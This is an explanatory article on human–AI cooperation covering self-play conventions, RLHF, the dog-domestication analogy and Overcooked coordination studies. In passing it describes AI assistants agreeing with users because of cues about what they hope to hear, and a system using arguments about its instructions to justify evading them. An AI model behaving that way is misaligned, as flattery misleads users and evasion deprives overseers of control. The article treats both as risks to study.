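# Cooperation between humans and AI systems that think differently, and what it requires of training

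## What cooperation between unequal minds involves

Human–AI cooperation is joint work by people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems on a task whose outcome depends on both. A human driver and a self-driving car cooperate when they meet at a junction, and so do a programmer and a program that writes code at her request. Researchers in machine learning, game theory and psychology all study it, partly because skill at a task has proved a weak predictor of the ability to do it with a partner. A strong chess engine, for example, can be a poor partner for a weak player.

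*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes cooperation as agents seeking ways to jointly improve their welfare. For a person and a machine, a narrower definition is enough, and it avoids the question of whether a machine has any welfare. Two agents cooperate when they act towards a shared result and each chooses its actions partly based on what the other does.

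A tool does not meet this definition, because its user does all the adapting. A calculator returns the same sum whatever the sum is for. Obedience also falls short, because an obedient agent ignores whatever the instruction leaves out. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) give the example of a user who asks an AI agent to build the best app it can with certain features. The user sets no spending limit but plainly does not want to pay an unlimited amount. In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) distinguish an agent that does what a person instructs from one that does what the person intends. Acting on intentions has its own risk, since a person can intend something foolish or harmful.

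Cooperation does not require equal standing. Dafoe and colleagues call the relation between a person and a machine "vertical", because one party is clearly the principal, the one whose goals count. Pay and reputation help keep a human subordinate working towards the principal's goal. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen point out that an AI agent's response to incentives is less clear and depends on how its developers trained it. Training must therefore do much of what an employment contract does for a human assistant.

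### Where people and AI systems differ

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) traces the character of human thought to three limits: people have limited time to learn, each brain has fixed computing power, and the contents of one brain cannot be copied into another. AI systems need not share these limits.

The gap in knowledge is the easiest to quantify. A person learns from well under a million hours of experience. GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, learned from over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which Griffiths equates to more than 5,000 years of uninterrupted speech. He illustrates the gap in memory with the Rubik's cube. A computer can solve any scrambled cube in at most 20 moves by looking up the path in a huge table. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves, but their method fits in a short booklet.

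People and AI systems can differ in how far ahead they search. In the board game Go, experts have found some machine play alien because they could not identify a goal behind individual moves. People break a long problem into subgoals because they cannot compute all the way to the end. A program with enough computation can choose a move for a small expected advantage many steps later, so there may be no subgoal behind the move.

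Speed changes how people can supervise AI agents. Gas Town, Steve Yegge's framework for running many coding agents at once, prioritizes throughput over precision. According to Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, people who delegate work to such a platform do not intend to review the result line by line.

Humans and AI systems each perceive some things better than the other. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026), a review of 50 works, describes systems that estimate a person's posture from radar or disturbances in a WiFi signal, which humans cannot sense. Yet Dafoe and colleagues report that self-driving cars that did well among other autonomous vehicles struggled with the assertiveness of human drivers, including the way they inch forward at an intersection.

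Humans and language models also make different errors. Moghaddam and Alipour note that language models rarely express doubt unprompted, and that their answers lean heavily towards overconfidence when users ask how confident they are. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) cites classic studies of group decisions, which found that members discuss what everybody already knows and neglect what only one of them knows. These differences could in principle let each side catch the other's errors, but users often take fluent output as evidence that it is correct.

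### What an agent learns and what two agents must share

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action from what it has observed. The rule can be written, as in a thermostat, or learned. In reinforcement learning, a program learns its policy by trying actions, receiving a number as reward, and shifting towards the actions that earned more. Self-play is training in which the other players are copies of the learner. It provides almost unlimited practice without human players. AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the best Go players in history, trained on several human lifetimes' worth of simulated play.

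Self-play, in which a program trains with copies of itself, suits contests where one side's gain is the other's loss. In two-player contests of this kind, an optimal policy guarantees a minimum score against any opponent, including one it has never met. An optimal policy for a shared task has no such guarantee. Suppose two drivers score 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. One program learns through self-play to keep left, another learns to keep right, and each scores 1 every time with its copies. When the two are paired, they score 0. Each has learned a convention, which is one of several equally good ways of acting together and works only if both partners use it. Neither training run would reveal this problem, and agents trained this way on a cooking game did badly with human partners.

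Partners can sometimes settle a convention by talking, but talking also requires common ground, which is what both partners know, and know that they both know, at a given point. Building it takes effort at the start and saves effort later. Dafoe and colleagues contrast scuba divers, who agree on a few hand signs with one precise meaning each, with users of American Sign Language, who put in far more effort and can then discuss almost anything. A request to carry "this box" into "the lounge" replaces a long series of movement instructions if both people have the same box and room in mind.

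A good partner must also allow for bounded rationality. People choose with limited time, memory and foresight, and so make predictable errors. *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) explains many biased human judgements as the result of using scarce mental resources sensibly. Someone who plans three steps ahead, for example, will miss a trap at the tenth step. A system that infers goals from behaviour and assumes perfect planning would have to conclude that the person wanted to end up in the trap.

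Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method behind most chat assistants, treats people differently. People first compare or rate answers to the same prompt. A separate reward model learns from these judgements to give any answer y to a prompt x a score, r(x, y). Reinforcement learning then shifts the assistant's policy towards answers with a high expected score. Chen and colleagues object that the score covers a single answer and doesn't account for what the person does with it or how the work turns out a week later.

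They propose to add up reward over the whole course of the joint work, with each step's reward depending on the human's action, the AI's action and the history so far. A pair is complementary at a given step when

r(human and AI act) > max [ r(human acts alone), r(AI acts alone) ].

A developer using a coding assistant may prefer instant code to a clarifying question, in which case the question would lose the comparison under RLHF. But the question can lead to a better program, so it can earn the higher reward when reward is summed over the whole job. The formula is so far a research agenda, and it is still unclear how to measure that reward in real work, where maintainable code and proper human oversight both count.

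### Three ways in which cooperation fails

Sometimes the system misreads the person. It infers the wrong goal, takes a slip for a choice, or assumes knowledge that the person lacks.

In other cases the person cannot follow or check the system. Its output may be correct but useless to them, or wrong in a way they cannot notice. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that explanations do not reliably help users tell when a system will fail, and can lead them to rely on it too much. Collins and colleagues cover both the machine's understanding of the person and the person's understanding of the machine in their requirements for a "thought partner", which should know the person's goals, beliefs and limits and act in ways that make sense to them.

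An AI system can also correctly identify what a person wants and then choose an action that does not serve it. Moghaddam and Alipour mention this "action gap" in current language models on tests of theory of mind, the ability to infer what somebody else believes or wants. Reinforcement learning gives no reason to expect otherwise, because a policy learns to use information only if using it earned reward. Tests can easily miss this failure, because such a model would get full marks on a test that only requires it to identify the user's goal.

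The distinction matters because the two failures need different remedies. A more accurate model of human behaviour reduces misreading but does not help a person faced with a proof she cannot check. The nine cases that follow, from dogs and their handlers to experts advised by an AI model, show which kind of training addresses each failure.

General ability does not seem to remove the problem. *CooperBench* (2026) tested coding agents that worked together and found that they did much worse than a single agent with the same total workload. The paper suggests that work with humans may depend on the same coordination abilities. That is plausible, but the reported result is for agents paired with agents, and the systems date from January 2026 or earlier.

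### Who should adapt to whom

One group of researchers wants the machine fitted to human cognition. Collins and colleagues would build explicit models of the person, including the person's limited memory and attention, into the system from the start, instead of hoping that such understanding emerges from more data. Gonzalez and Malloy (2026), in *Toward Complementary Intelligence*, distinguish cognitive AI, which models how people perceive, learn and decide, from machine AI, which reaches high performance through optimisation on large amounts of data. They propose to connect the two by four routes:

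- aligning the internal representations of humans and machines;
- using machine AI to translate goals into a form that cognitive AI can work with;
- using cognitive AI to generate human-like data for training machine AI;
- letting both kinds of system adapt to each other over time.

*Human–AI complementarity needs augmentation, not emulation* raises an objection to an earlier proposal by Gonzalez and Hoda Heidari that also applies here. It questions why a helper should mirror human cognition at all if that includes noise and bias, which a good partner would compensate for. The objection is sound against a system that copies human errors into its own decisions, but much weaker against one that predicts those errors in order to allow for them, and the paper itself calls for human and machine to model each other's relevant features.

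*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) analyses a trade-off between an AI that agrees with people, which gains their trust, and one that is strong where they are weak, which improves the team's performance. It concludes that no single model can fully do both, and proposes switching between specialised models depending on the situation.

The other group expects people and machines to adjust to each other. Shen and colleagues, who reviewed over 400 papers, add "aligning humans to AI" to the usual task of aligning AI to humans. By this they mean helping people understand, criticise and work with AI systems, and change their own habits where useful. Li and Song (2025), in *Co-Alignment*, go further and criticise RLHF for treating human cognition as fixed. In their navigation experiment, an AI must cross a grid of 64 squares but sees only the nine squares around it. A partner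 who sees the whole map helps by sending short messages. The pair reached the goal in 85.5% of runs when both sides could adapt, compared with 70.3% when only the AI adapted.

The number calls for caution because the "human" in this task was a neural network with some artificial noise in its messages. The experiment therefore shows that two adaptable programs can outdo a pair in which one stays fixed. The weaker pair also lacked an instructor module and a component that maps one side's representations onto the other's, so it is hard to credit the whole difference to mutual adaptation.

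There is little evidence from real partnerships. Of the 50 works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed, 23 involved no adaptation on either side, 12 showed people adapting to the AI, 8 showed the AI adapting to people, and 7 showed both. Only 11 of the 50 observed more than one episode. They chose the works to cover the range of mechanisms, not to count every study in the field, but claims about how people and machines get used to each other over months clearly rest on few observations.

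### From the 2020 agenda to 2026

The choice between tool and teammate is older than machine learning. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces it to the computing pioneers J. C. R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart. Engelbart's framework for extending human intellect, which led to a 1968 demonstration of the computer mouse and hypertext, included training the person as one of its components.

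*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (December 2020) set out a research programme on cooperation for the designers of machine-learning systems. It objected that the field's best-known successes, such as chess, Go and poker, came from games of pure conflict, which leave no room for cooperation. A rough keyword count supported this. About 10–15% of machine-learning papers' citations of multi-agent work were to work on such games, compared with 2% for economics papers. The programme covered four capabilities: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. It concentrated on situations with several principals and left the vertical relation between one person and one machine largely to alignment research. However, it did say that common ground, which it treated as part of communication, was perhaps hardest to establish between humans and machines.

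By 2026 that vertical relation had become a central research topic. In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) take it as given that people and AI will work together on critical decisions, and ask how to organise the work so that the team outperforms both the people and the AI alone. Gonzalez and Malloy's proposal appeared in a special issue of *Current Directions in Psychological Science* (2026) on human and machine intelligence. The same issue included dissent. The Association for Psychological Science's *What Do Human and Machine Minds Have to Offer Each Other?* (2026) reports that Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest consider the foundations of both psychology and AI shaky and do not expect combining the two to make them firmer. Even researchers who favour the combination acknowledge a gap. At a workshop that Chen and colleagues held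 in September 2025, the 70 participants from machine learning and the social sciences most often named the lack of sufficient theory about how humans and AI interact as an obstacle.

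## Dogs and people: a partnership that already works

Dogs were the first animals that people domesticated. *Human-directed sociability in the domestic dog* (Boada and Wirobski, 2025) dates the start of domestication to between 15,000 and 33,000 years ago. Dogs now herd sheep, work with the police and lead blind people through traffic, probably without understanding why people want these things done. A guide dog and its handler each give and accept information as they act together, according to *How Dogs Perceive Humans and How Humans Should Treat Their Pet Dogs*.

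Researchers have studied this partnership more closely than any other between people and a very different kind of mind. Much of their evidence comes from one simple experiment, which works with almost any animal that will walk to a bowl of food.

### The pointing test

In the pointing test, an animal uses a human gesture to find hidden food. *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures* (Gácsi, Győri and colleagues, 2009) describes a strict version. The experimenter rubs food on two plastic bowls so that both smell of it. In a few warm-up trials, she drops meat into one of them in full view to teach the animal that the bowls can hold food. For a test trial, she turns away, puts meat into one bowl and sets both on the floor about 1.5 metres apart, while a handler holds the animal on a leash 2.5 metres away. She makes eye contact with the animal, points to the baited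 bowl for one second and returns her hand to her chest. The handler lets go only after that. The animal gets the meat only if it chooses the right bowl.

An animal that ignores the gesture is right about half the time, so researchers compare its score with 50%. They also need to rule out smell. When the experimenter didn't point, adult wolves chose at random.

Small changes to the gesture make a large difference to how hard the task is. If the finger stays next to the bowl while the animal chooses, the animal can succeed by walking to the hand. The task is harder when the hand stays more than 50 cm from the bowl and disappears before the animal moves, because the animal must remember a direction.

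### Dogs, wolves and chimpanzees

Earlier evidence showed that dogs are better than great apes at using human signals to find food. Hare, Brown and colleagues (2002), in *The Domestication of Social Cognition in Dogs*, compared seven adult dogs with seven adult wolves. The experimenter tapped the container with the food while looking at it, pointed while looking at it, or pointed while looking straight ahead. Udell, Dorey and Wynne (2010), in *What did domestication do to dogs?*, summarise the results. As a group, the dogs succeeded with all three signals, and the wolves succeeded only when the experimenter pointed while looking at the container. Every dog beat chance on at least one signal, but no individual wolf did.

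Hare also tested 32 puppies between 9 and 26 weeks old, some with little previous human contact. They too found the food more reliably than chimpanzees and wolves, as Harvard Magazine's *Best Friend Bests Chimp* (2003) reports. However, *Self domestication and the evolution of language* describes the true ability of apes on such tasks as a matter of debate.

Gácsi and colleagues later repeated the comparison between dogs and wolves at three ages. People had hand-raised all the wolves from the first ten days of life.

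| Age | Distance from finger to bowl | Dogs | Hand-raised wolves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | about 30 cm | 61.4% correct (7 animals), not clearly above chance | 66% correct (9 animals), above chance |
| 4 months | more than 50 cm | above chance (7 animals) | at chance (7 animals) |
| Adult | more than 50 cm | above chance (8 animals) | above chance (8 animals), no different from the dogs |

The youngest wolves did as well as the dog puppies, but only if we leave out the four of 13 that researchers could not test even after a second attempt. At every age, the wolves struggled more on the leash and took longer to look the experimenter in the face. Adult wolves that made eye contact sooner also chose correctly more often (a correlation of −0.86, though from only seven animals). Some of what looks like skill at reading gestures may therefore be willingness to pay attention to a person.

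All these groups are tiny. The largest test so far, *ManyDogs 1* (Espinosa, Stevens and colleagues, 2023), covered 455 dogs at 20 research sites and found a weaker effect than earlier work. In one condition the experimenter made eye contact and said the dog's name before pointing. In the other she cleared her throat and pointed without eye contact. Dogs followed the point more often than chance in both conditions, with no significant difference between them. Young children, by contrast, follow a point only after a clear sign that the adult means to tell them something. The ManyDogs Project (2024), the consortium that ran the study, concludes that dogs "only weakly followed points" under its method. Dogs do use human gestures, but this result gives little support to the idea that they take them as messages.

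### Selection or upbringing

Hare and colleagues concluded that domestication had selected dogs for social abilities that let them communicate with people in unique ways. Udell and colleagues call this the Domestication Hypothesis. In its original form, it predicts that dogs will outperform wolves on tests of these abilities and that an animal's experience with people will not affect its score.

Udell and colleagues propose a Two Stage Hypothesis instead. An animal must first come to accept people as companions, which happens most easily during a sensitive period early in life. It must then learn that following human arms and hands leads to food or other rewards. No one has to teach this deliberately, because people use their hands to fill the food bowl, offer treats and throw the ball, and each time the dog gains something by going where the hand goes.

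The strongest evidence for the first account comes from very young dogs. In a study that Udell and colleagues cite, puppies already succeeded at six weeks and did not improve with age. A team led by Emily Bray tested 375 eight-week-old future assistance dogs. According to the University of Arizona, these puppies had had little one-on-one contact with people, yet they followed points above chance from the first trial. Using the puppies' pedigrees, the researchers estimated that more than 40% of the variation was genetic.

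In *Is dogs' heritable performance in socio-cognitive tasks truly social?*, Cimarelli and Range (2022) accept that the trait is heritable but question whether it is social. The pointing finger stayed close to the cup until the puppy chose, so some puppies may have done better simply because they could concentrate for longer. The puppies also met people every day, so they had many chances to learn.

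Upbringing better explains differences within a species. Udell and colleagues report that well-socialised wolves outperformed dogs in one of their studies, and that shelter dogs did worse than both wolves and pet dogs. *The Indispensable Dog* adds that many other species, wild as well as domesticated, follow human pointing once they have experience of people. Dogs also learn very quickly. Pet dogs that followed their owners' pointing without training learned in fewer than 30 rewarded trials to go to the container their owners had not pointed to.

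Each side has found flaws in the other's experiments. Hare's team tested its wolves outdoors through a fence and its dogs indoors without one. When Udell and colleagues tested pet dogs outdoors, a fence lowered their scores by a similar amount. Gácsi and colleagues object that the wolves in the Udell study could still see the pointing arm as they chose. They also argue that training with a clicker, whose sound the animals had learned to associate with food, had probably affected their scores.

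Adult wolves can match dogs, which suggests that experience matters, but this doesn't show that dogs and wolves are equal at birth. *Evidence for the communicative function of human-directed gazing* reviews work in which dogs looked at people more than wolves of the same age did, even when the wolves had had much more human contact. Gácsi and colleagues therefore suggest that selection and experience reinforce each other, since selection made dogs calmer and readier to look at people, which helps them learn more from each encounter. *Free-ranging dogs show age related plasticity* reports findings that fit this explanation. Pups followed points most readily, but only adults adjusted to experience, becoming more likely to follow a point after the last one had led to food.

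### Foxes bred for tameness

Dmitri Belyaev's fox experiment, which began in the Soviet Union in the late 1950s, shows how much selection for temperament can do. His team scored silver foxes on how they reacted to a person approaching the cage, a hand inside it and food offered by hand. It bred only the tamest, about 3% of the males and 8–10% of the females. The team did not raise the foxes in human homes or select them for following gestures.

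Udell and colleagues report that in the sixth generation, 4 of 213 foxes in the tame group reacted to repeated handling without fear or aggression. By the thirtieth generation, almost half of the pups met this standard, but after 42 generations 30% still did not. Physical changes that the breeding team had not selected for, such as floppy ears and patchy coats, appeared by the eighth generation.

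Hare and others later gave the pointing test to young foxes from the experiment. The tame foxes did as well as dog puppies of the same age, while ordinary foxes beat chance but did worse. One reading is that skill with human signals can arise as a by-product of tameness. Udell and colleagues point to a confound in the timing of the test. The foxes were two to four months old, so many of the tame ones were still in their sensitive period for socialisation, which lasts 12 weeks or more in the tame line. The ordinary foxes had left theirs, which ends at about 45 days. On either reading, breeders got an animal that works more easily with people without having to select for understanding of people.

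### Clever Hans

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed able to do arithmetic. He tapped out the answers with a hoof, even when his owner was away. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse failed when the questioner did not know the answer or stood out of sight. Questioners unknowingly leaned forward slightly as the tapping began and straightened up when it reached the right number, and Hans stopped at that movement.

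Ivan Pavlov had the same problem in his work on conditioning in dogs. According to Udell and colleagues, he found that experimenters gave the dog signals through their blinks, posture and breathing even when they tried to keep still.

Hans cooperated well by one standard, since he did what people wanted whenever they were there to show him. But he had learned to follow people's cues and could not do arithmetic. A dog that runs to the right bowl may likewise have learned only that food tends to lie beyond the end of an arm. That rule works as long as the person points at the right bowl, but a dog that has learned nothing more will also go to the wrong bowl if the person points there by mistake. To find out whether an animal understands the goal or only follows the cue, a tester has to remove the cue or separate it from the goal, as Pfungst did by using questioners who did not know the answer.

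The same caution applies to tests of AI systems. An assistant may agree with a user because it has worked out the answer or because the user's wording revealed what she hoped to hear. A test in which the user is always right cannot distinguish between these two reasons.

### From domestication to AI

The domestication argument about AI begins with a difference between people and animals. Adults can question whether a rule is fair and agree to change it, whereas a dog can learn not to bite the postman but cannot help decide what the rule should be. People still live safely with dogs because they have bred them for suitable traits, trained them to follow rules and held owners responsible for the damage their dogs do.

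Advocates of "moral machines" want to build AI agents that make moral decisions. According to the domestication argument, they will fall short if they aim for full moral agency, which includes the ability to criticise and revise the rules. If they settle for a machine that applies rules, it may behave acceptably, but it won't be a moral agent. On this view, it would be better to accept this remaining difference between humans and machines and treat AI agents much as people treat working animals. People would write the rules and bear the liability. The rules would be stricter the more autonomously an agent acts and the more its users depend on it. The law would ban agents that their owners could not make safe, as it bans some dangerous animals.

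Dogs support the central claim, because a dog and handler can work together without sharing a moral theory, and perhaps without the dog understanding that a gesture is a message. The research also suggests that training has to supply a readiness to attend to people and rewards for acting on what they signal. But the argument also depends on showing that whatever keeps dogs safe would keep AI agents safe, and the comparison is much weaker there.

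Strong selection changed the foxes' behaviour within a few decades, and developers can change a model far faster than breeders can change a species. The most common objection, that domestication took thousands of years, therefore matters less than it seems. The main advantage of a long domestication was that people lived alongside the animals throughout and could discover their faults at small scale. A developer can release the same model to millions of users at once, so a fault that testing missed reaches all of them.

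A more serious difficulty is that a handler has the advantage over the dog in most of the ways that matter. The dog may run faster and have a better sense of smell, but the handler can use a leash, shut a door and see whether the dog has done what she asked. The pointing test depends on this advantage, because the experimenter knows where the food is and the dog does not. A trainer who did not know which bowl held the food could not reliably reward the right choice. With a capable AI system, the advantage is often reversed, and the person may be unable to check the proof or program she asked for.

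Boada and Wirobski mention that dogs may also stay close to people because they are more deferential than wolves, not only because they are more sociable. If so, part of the partnership's safety comes from dogs' disposition to give way. A model trained to be helpful may not acquire this disposition, so developers would have to train and test for it separately.

Capability may also grow after people have decided to trust the system. A breeder can expect the next litter to be about as strong and clever as the last, but an AI developer usually tries to make the next model more capable, and that model may exceed its trainers at the tasks they need to supervise. The old model's good behaviour is then weak evidence of how the new one will behave, because the new one has options the old one lacked. Liability gives the owner a reason to be careful, but it does not help her notice a harmful action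 she cannot understand.

The moral half of the argument is also dated, as it took GPT-3 as its example of a language model that lacks real understanding. Later models can criticise a rule and propose exceptions to it in plain language. This does not make them moral agents, since a model can state a good reason without acting on it, but it is no longer obvious that they resemble dogs in this respect. A system that can argue about its instructions can also use those arguments to justify evading them.

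The domestication argument is therefore most convincing for agents whose work a person can see, judge and interrupt, such as a warehouse robot that carries boxes between marked shelves, and least convincing for agents that work unsupervised on problems their owners cannot solve.

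## A cooking game: agents trained with copies of themselves meet people

A program trained by self-play has only played with copies of itself. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested how much this matters when such a program has to work with a person. They built a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which players run a kitchen together. Their version has since become a standard test of cooperation between people and trained agents. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count more than 700 papers that use it to study how agents cope with new partners.

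### The game

Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. At each time step, a cook can move one square in any of four directions, stand still, or use whatever is in front of it. To make a soup, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, transfer the soup to a plate and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup earns both cooks 20 points, so neither can gain at the other's expense.

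The five original kitchens pose different problems:

- Cramped Room has so little space that the cooks easily collide.
- In Asymmetric Advantages, one cook is better placed to fill the pots and the other to deliver the soup.
- Coordination Ring is a loop, and the cooks block each other if they go round it in opposite directions.
- In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone.
- In Counter Circuit, it is quicker to pass onions across the central counter than to carry them round it, but this is not obvious.

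Researchers use the game to measure zero-shot coordination, the ability to work well with a new partner without practicing together first. Tests with people are expensive, so most researchers begin with cross-play, which pairs agents trained separately. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers run the same training program several times from different random starting points and then pair agents from different runs. If the agents score much better with their own copies than in cross-play, each run has probably produced its own conventions.

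### Why self-play agents do badly with people

Carroll and colleagues trained some agents by pure self-play and others in small groups that practised with one another. Both kinds scored very well with their usual partners, but their scores fell sharply when they played with a program that imitated human players.

Some of the failures were easy to see. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot. When a person decided to fill the bottom one, the agent waited for a soup that never came. In Coordination Ring, an agent usually moved in one direction for a given part of the task, and it kept colliding with the person until the person gave way.

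This rigidity comes from self-play, as it did with the two drivers who learned to keep to different sides of the road. To see how it develops, suppose that two cooks meet in a corridor and score 1 if both pass on the left or both on the right, and 0 otherwise. If one goes left with probability p and the other with probability q, their expected score is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

In self-play, both cooks follow the same policy, so p = q. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when both always go left or both always go right. Suppose the untrained agent happens to go left 51% of the time. Going left then matches its copy slightly more often than going right does, and training strengthens this bias until the agent always goes left. After that, going right would only lower its score.

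With a partner who goes left and right equally often, q = 0.5 and the expected score is 0.5, whatever p is. No agent can do better if the partner chooses at random every time, but people tend to have habits. Suppose half of all partners always go left, the other half always go right, and each pair meets ten times. The self-play agent scores 10 with one half and 0 with the other, an average of 5. An agent that picks a side at random and then repeats whatever its partner did last averages 9.5, because it risks a mismatch only at the first meeting.

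Self-play will not find this better policy. An agent whose copy always goes left has nothing to adapt to, and if two copies of the adaptive agent started on opposite sides, they would swap sides forever.

The other player's mistakes also do more damage in a shared task than in a contest. In Carroll and colleagues' example of a contest, a program that prepares for its opponent's best reply expects 3 points and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In their example of a shared task, the program aims for an outcome worth 8 points to both sides, but its partner makes a mistake and they end up with 1.

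### Training against an imitation of people

The most direct remedy is to train the agent with a partner that plays like a person instead of with a copy of itself. Let S(A, B) denote the average joint score when policies A and B play together. Self-play trains a policy C to maximise S(C, C). Carroll and colleagues instead maximised S(C, H), where H is a human model, a program that predicts what a person would do.

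They built H by behaviour cloning. They recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen, split the recordings in two, and trained a small neural network on each part to predict a player's next action from the current situation. One of these clones served as the training partner, and the other stood in for a new human player in tests.

Training with the clone from the start often failed, because the agent let the clone do all the cooking and collected the points. So in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, the researchers began with self-play and gradually brought in the clone. The resulting agents did much better with the second clone than agents trained only with self-play. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used both pots, depending on the situation.

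A human model can also lower an agent's score if the agent relies on it too heavily. Carroll and colleagues tried a planner, a program that searches ahead for the best sequence of actions. It did well when it had an exact model of its partner, but when it planned around one clone and played with the other, it got stuck in loops and could score much worse than a planner with no human model.

In the test with people, 60 participants recruited online each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agents trained with the clone scored higher than both alternatives in three kitchens and about the same as the better alternative in the other two. Overall, their advantage over self-play was significant (p = .01), but smaller than in simulation.

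The researchers excluded 41 games that were incomplete or in which the person did nothing or was plainly uncooperative, for instance by getting in the agent's way to see what it would do. With these games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = .06). Leaving out people who were not trying to cooperate is reasonable, but a product would have such users too.

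Carroll and colleagues suspect that the effect shrank because people adapted. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play agents kept to one route to the serving counter, and people learned to stay out of it. The clone could not learn during a game, so simulation overstated how much a rigid partner hurts performance and did not reveal that people were the ones adapting.

Recordings of human play are expensive to collect. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, needed far fewer recordings when they started the human model from near-optimal play and then used the recordings to teach it how people fall short of that standard. The building assistant discussed later uses human models that combine imitation with planning. Some developers train chat assistants with simulated users.

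### Training with partners of different skill

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, did without recordings. Their method, fictitious co-play, has two stages. They first trained 32 self-play agents from different random starting points, so that different agents would settle on different conventions. They saved three versions of each: untrained, halfway to its final score and fully trained. This gave them a pool P of 96 partners. They then trained a new agent C to maximise its average score over the pool,

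average of S(C, p) over all partners p in P.

The partners no longer learned at this stage, so all the adapting fell to C.

The less skilled partners were essential. Strouse and colleagues compared the first agent with a second one that they trained only with the fully trained partners. The table shows the average number of soups that each agent and its partner delivered per game.

| Partner in the test | Trained with partners of all three skill levels | Trained with fully trained partners only |
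|---|---|---|
| Clone of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

An agent trained only with experts presumably depends on help that beginners do not give. People also stood still for much of the game, which fully trained self-play agents rarely do but half-trained ones may.

In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with different agents in different kitchens. After every two games, they said which of the two partners they preferred. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered the most soups (p < .001 against every alternative), and people preferred it to all the others, including an agent trained with a clone. The fictitious co-play agent also moved more than the others in every kitchen but one, which suggests that it got stuck less often. One participant noticed that some partners seemed to know how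 to move around a person, while others waited for the person to move.

The comparison put behaviour cloning at some disadvantage. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five human games per kitchen and used half of that data for the training partner, so their clone had less training data than the one Carroll and colleagues made. The study shows that human recordings are not necessary for a good partner in this game, but it does not rule out that they would help. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining varied partners with human-like ones, and warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large pool of partners.

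### An adversary that looks for difficult partners

A fixed pool wastes training time on partners that the agent can already handle. One alternative is to train a second program, an adversary, to find partners with whom the agent does badly. If the adversary's objective is simply to make the joint score as low as possible, it can choose partners that refuse to cook. Such partners can even learn a kind of secret handshake, so that they cooperate with copies that complete it and sabotage everyone else.

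*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called GOAT, short for Generative Online Adversarial Training. GOAT uses a generative model, a neural network that learns from 100,000 games between simulated cooks to describe a style of play with 16 numbers. Given any 16 numbers, the model can produce a partner that plays in the corresponding style. The adversary can choose the numbers but cannot change the model, so the partners stay close to the kinds of cooperative play the model has learned.

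The second safeguard is the objective. The adversary looks for a partner P with high regret, defined as

regret = S(P, P) − S(P, C),

and the agent C trains to reduce it. Suppose one partner stands in a corner and scores 0 with everybody. Its regret is 0 − 0 = 0, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing it. Another partner scores 100 with its copy and 40 with C. Its regret is 60, because good cooperation with it is clearly possible and C has not yet learned how. When Chaudhary and colleagues gave the adversary the simpler goal of lowering the joint score, it did fixate on poor partners, including one that stood still in a corner, and the agent trained with them performed worse.

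In the human study, forty people each played six rounds, one with each of six types of agent. The researchers used Counter Circuit and a harder kitchen, Multi-Strategy Counter, in which cooks can make soup from onions or tomatoes and must work out which one their partner is using. In the harder kitchen, GOAT scored 38% more than the previous best method, which used the same kind of generative model but picked partners at random. In Counter Circuit, the difference between the two methods was not significant, perhaps because both were close to the best possible score.

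The 38% is more informative than the paper's significance tests. One test gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸⁰, which 40 people playing one round per agent could hardly produce. The test probably used units smaller than whole rounds as independent data points. The adversary can find only styles of play that the generative model can produce. That model learned from simulated cooks, so the adversary will not discover a human habit that none of them had.

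### Many kitchens instead of many partners

All the agents described so far learned one kitchen at a time. Carroll and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that an agent trained on many kitchens might have to learn more general ways of coordinating, perhaps closer to the ones people use. Jha and colleagues tested this idea six years later under the name cross-environment cooperation (CEC). They went back to plain self-play but changed the kitchen from game to game. The objective is

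average of S(C, C) over all kitchens m,

with no other partners at all. Their program can generate about 10¹⁷ different kitchens, each of which two cooks can solve. They kept the five original kitchens out of training to use as a test.

The first test was a small game in which two agents must step onto two different green squares. Self-play agents trained on one layout each learned a fixed assignment, such as "red goes up, blue goes down", and failed with partners from other runs. Fictitious co-play agents did better on the layout they knew, but failed when the squares moved. The CEC agents had never seen the test layout, but they scored 0.931 with new partners, compared with 0.955 for an agent that responded perfectly.

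The same difference appeared in Overcooked. On 100 new kitchens, the agents trained on a single kitchen scored 0, even those that had practised with varied partners. Jha and colleagues think these agents had learned sequences of movements, such as going to the third square from the left and using whatever is there, instead of the steps of making soup.

Their human study had 80 participants, 40 in Counter Circuit and 40 in Coordination Ring. Each person played rounds of 200 steps with the different agents in random order and rated them on seven qualities. The CEC agents had never trained in either kitchen, yet they scored higher with people than fictitious co-play agents that had (p < .001). They scored lower than agents that had trained in the test kitchen with E3T, a method that makes the training partner partly random and adds a network that predicts what the partner will do.

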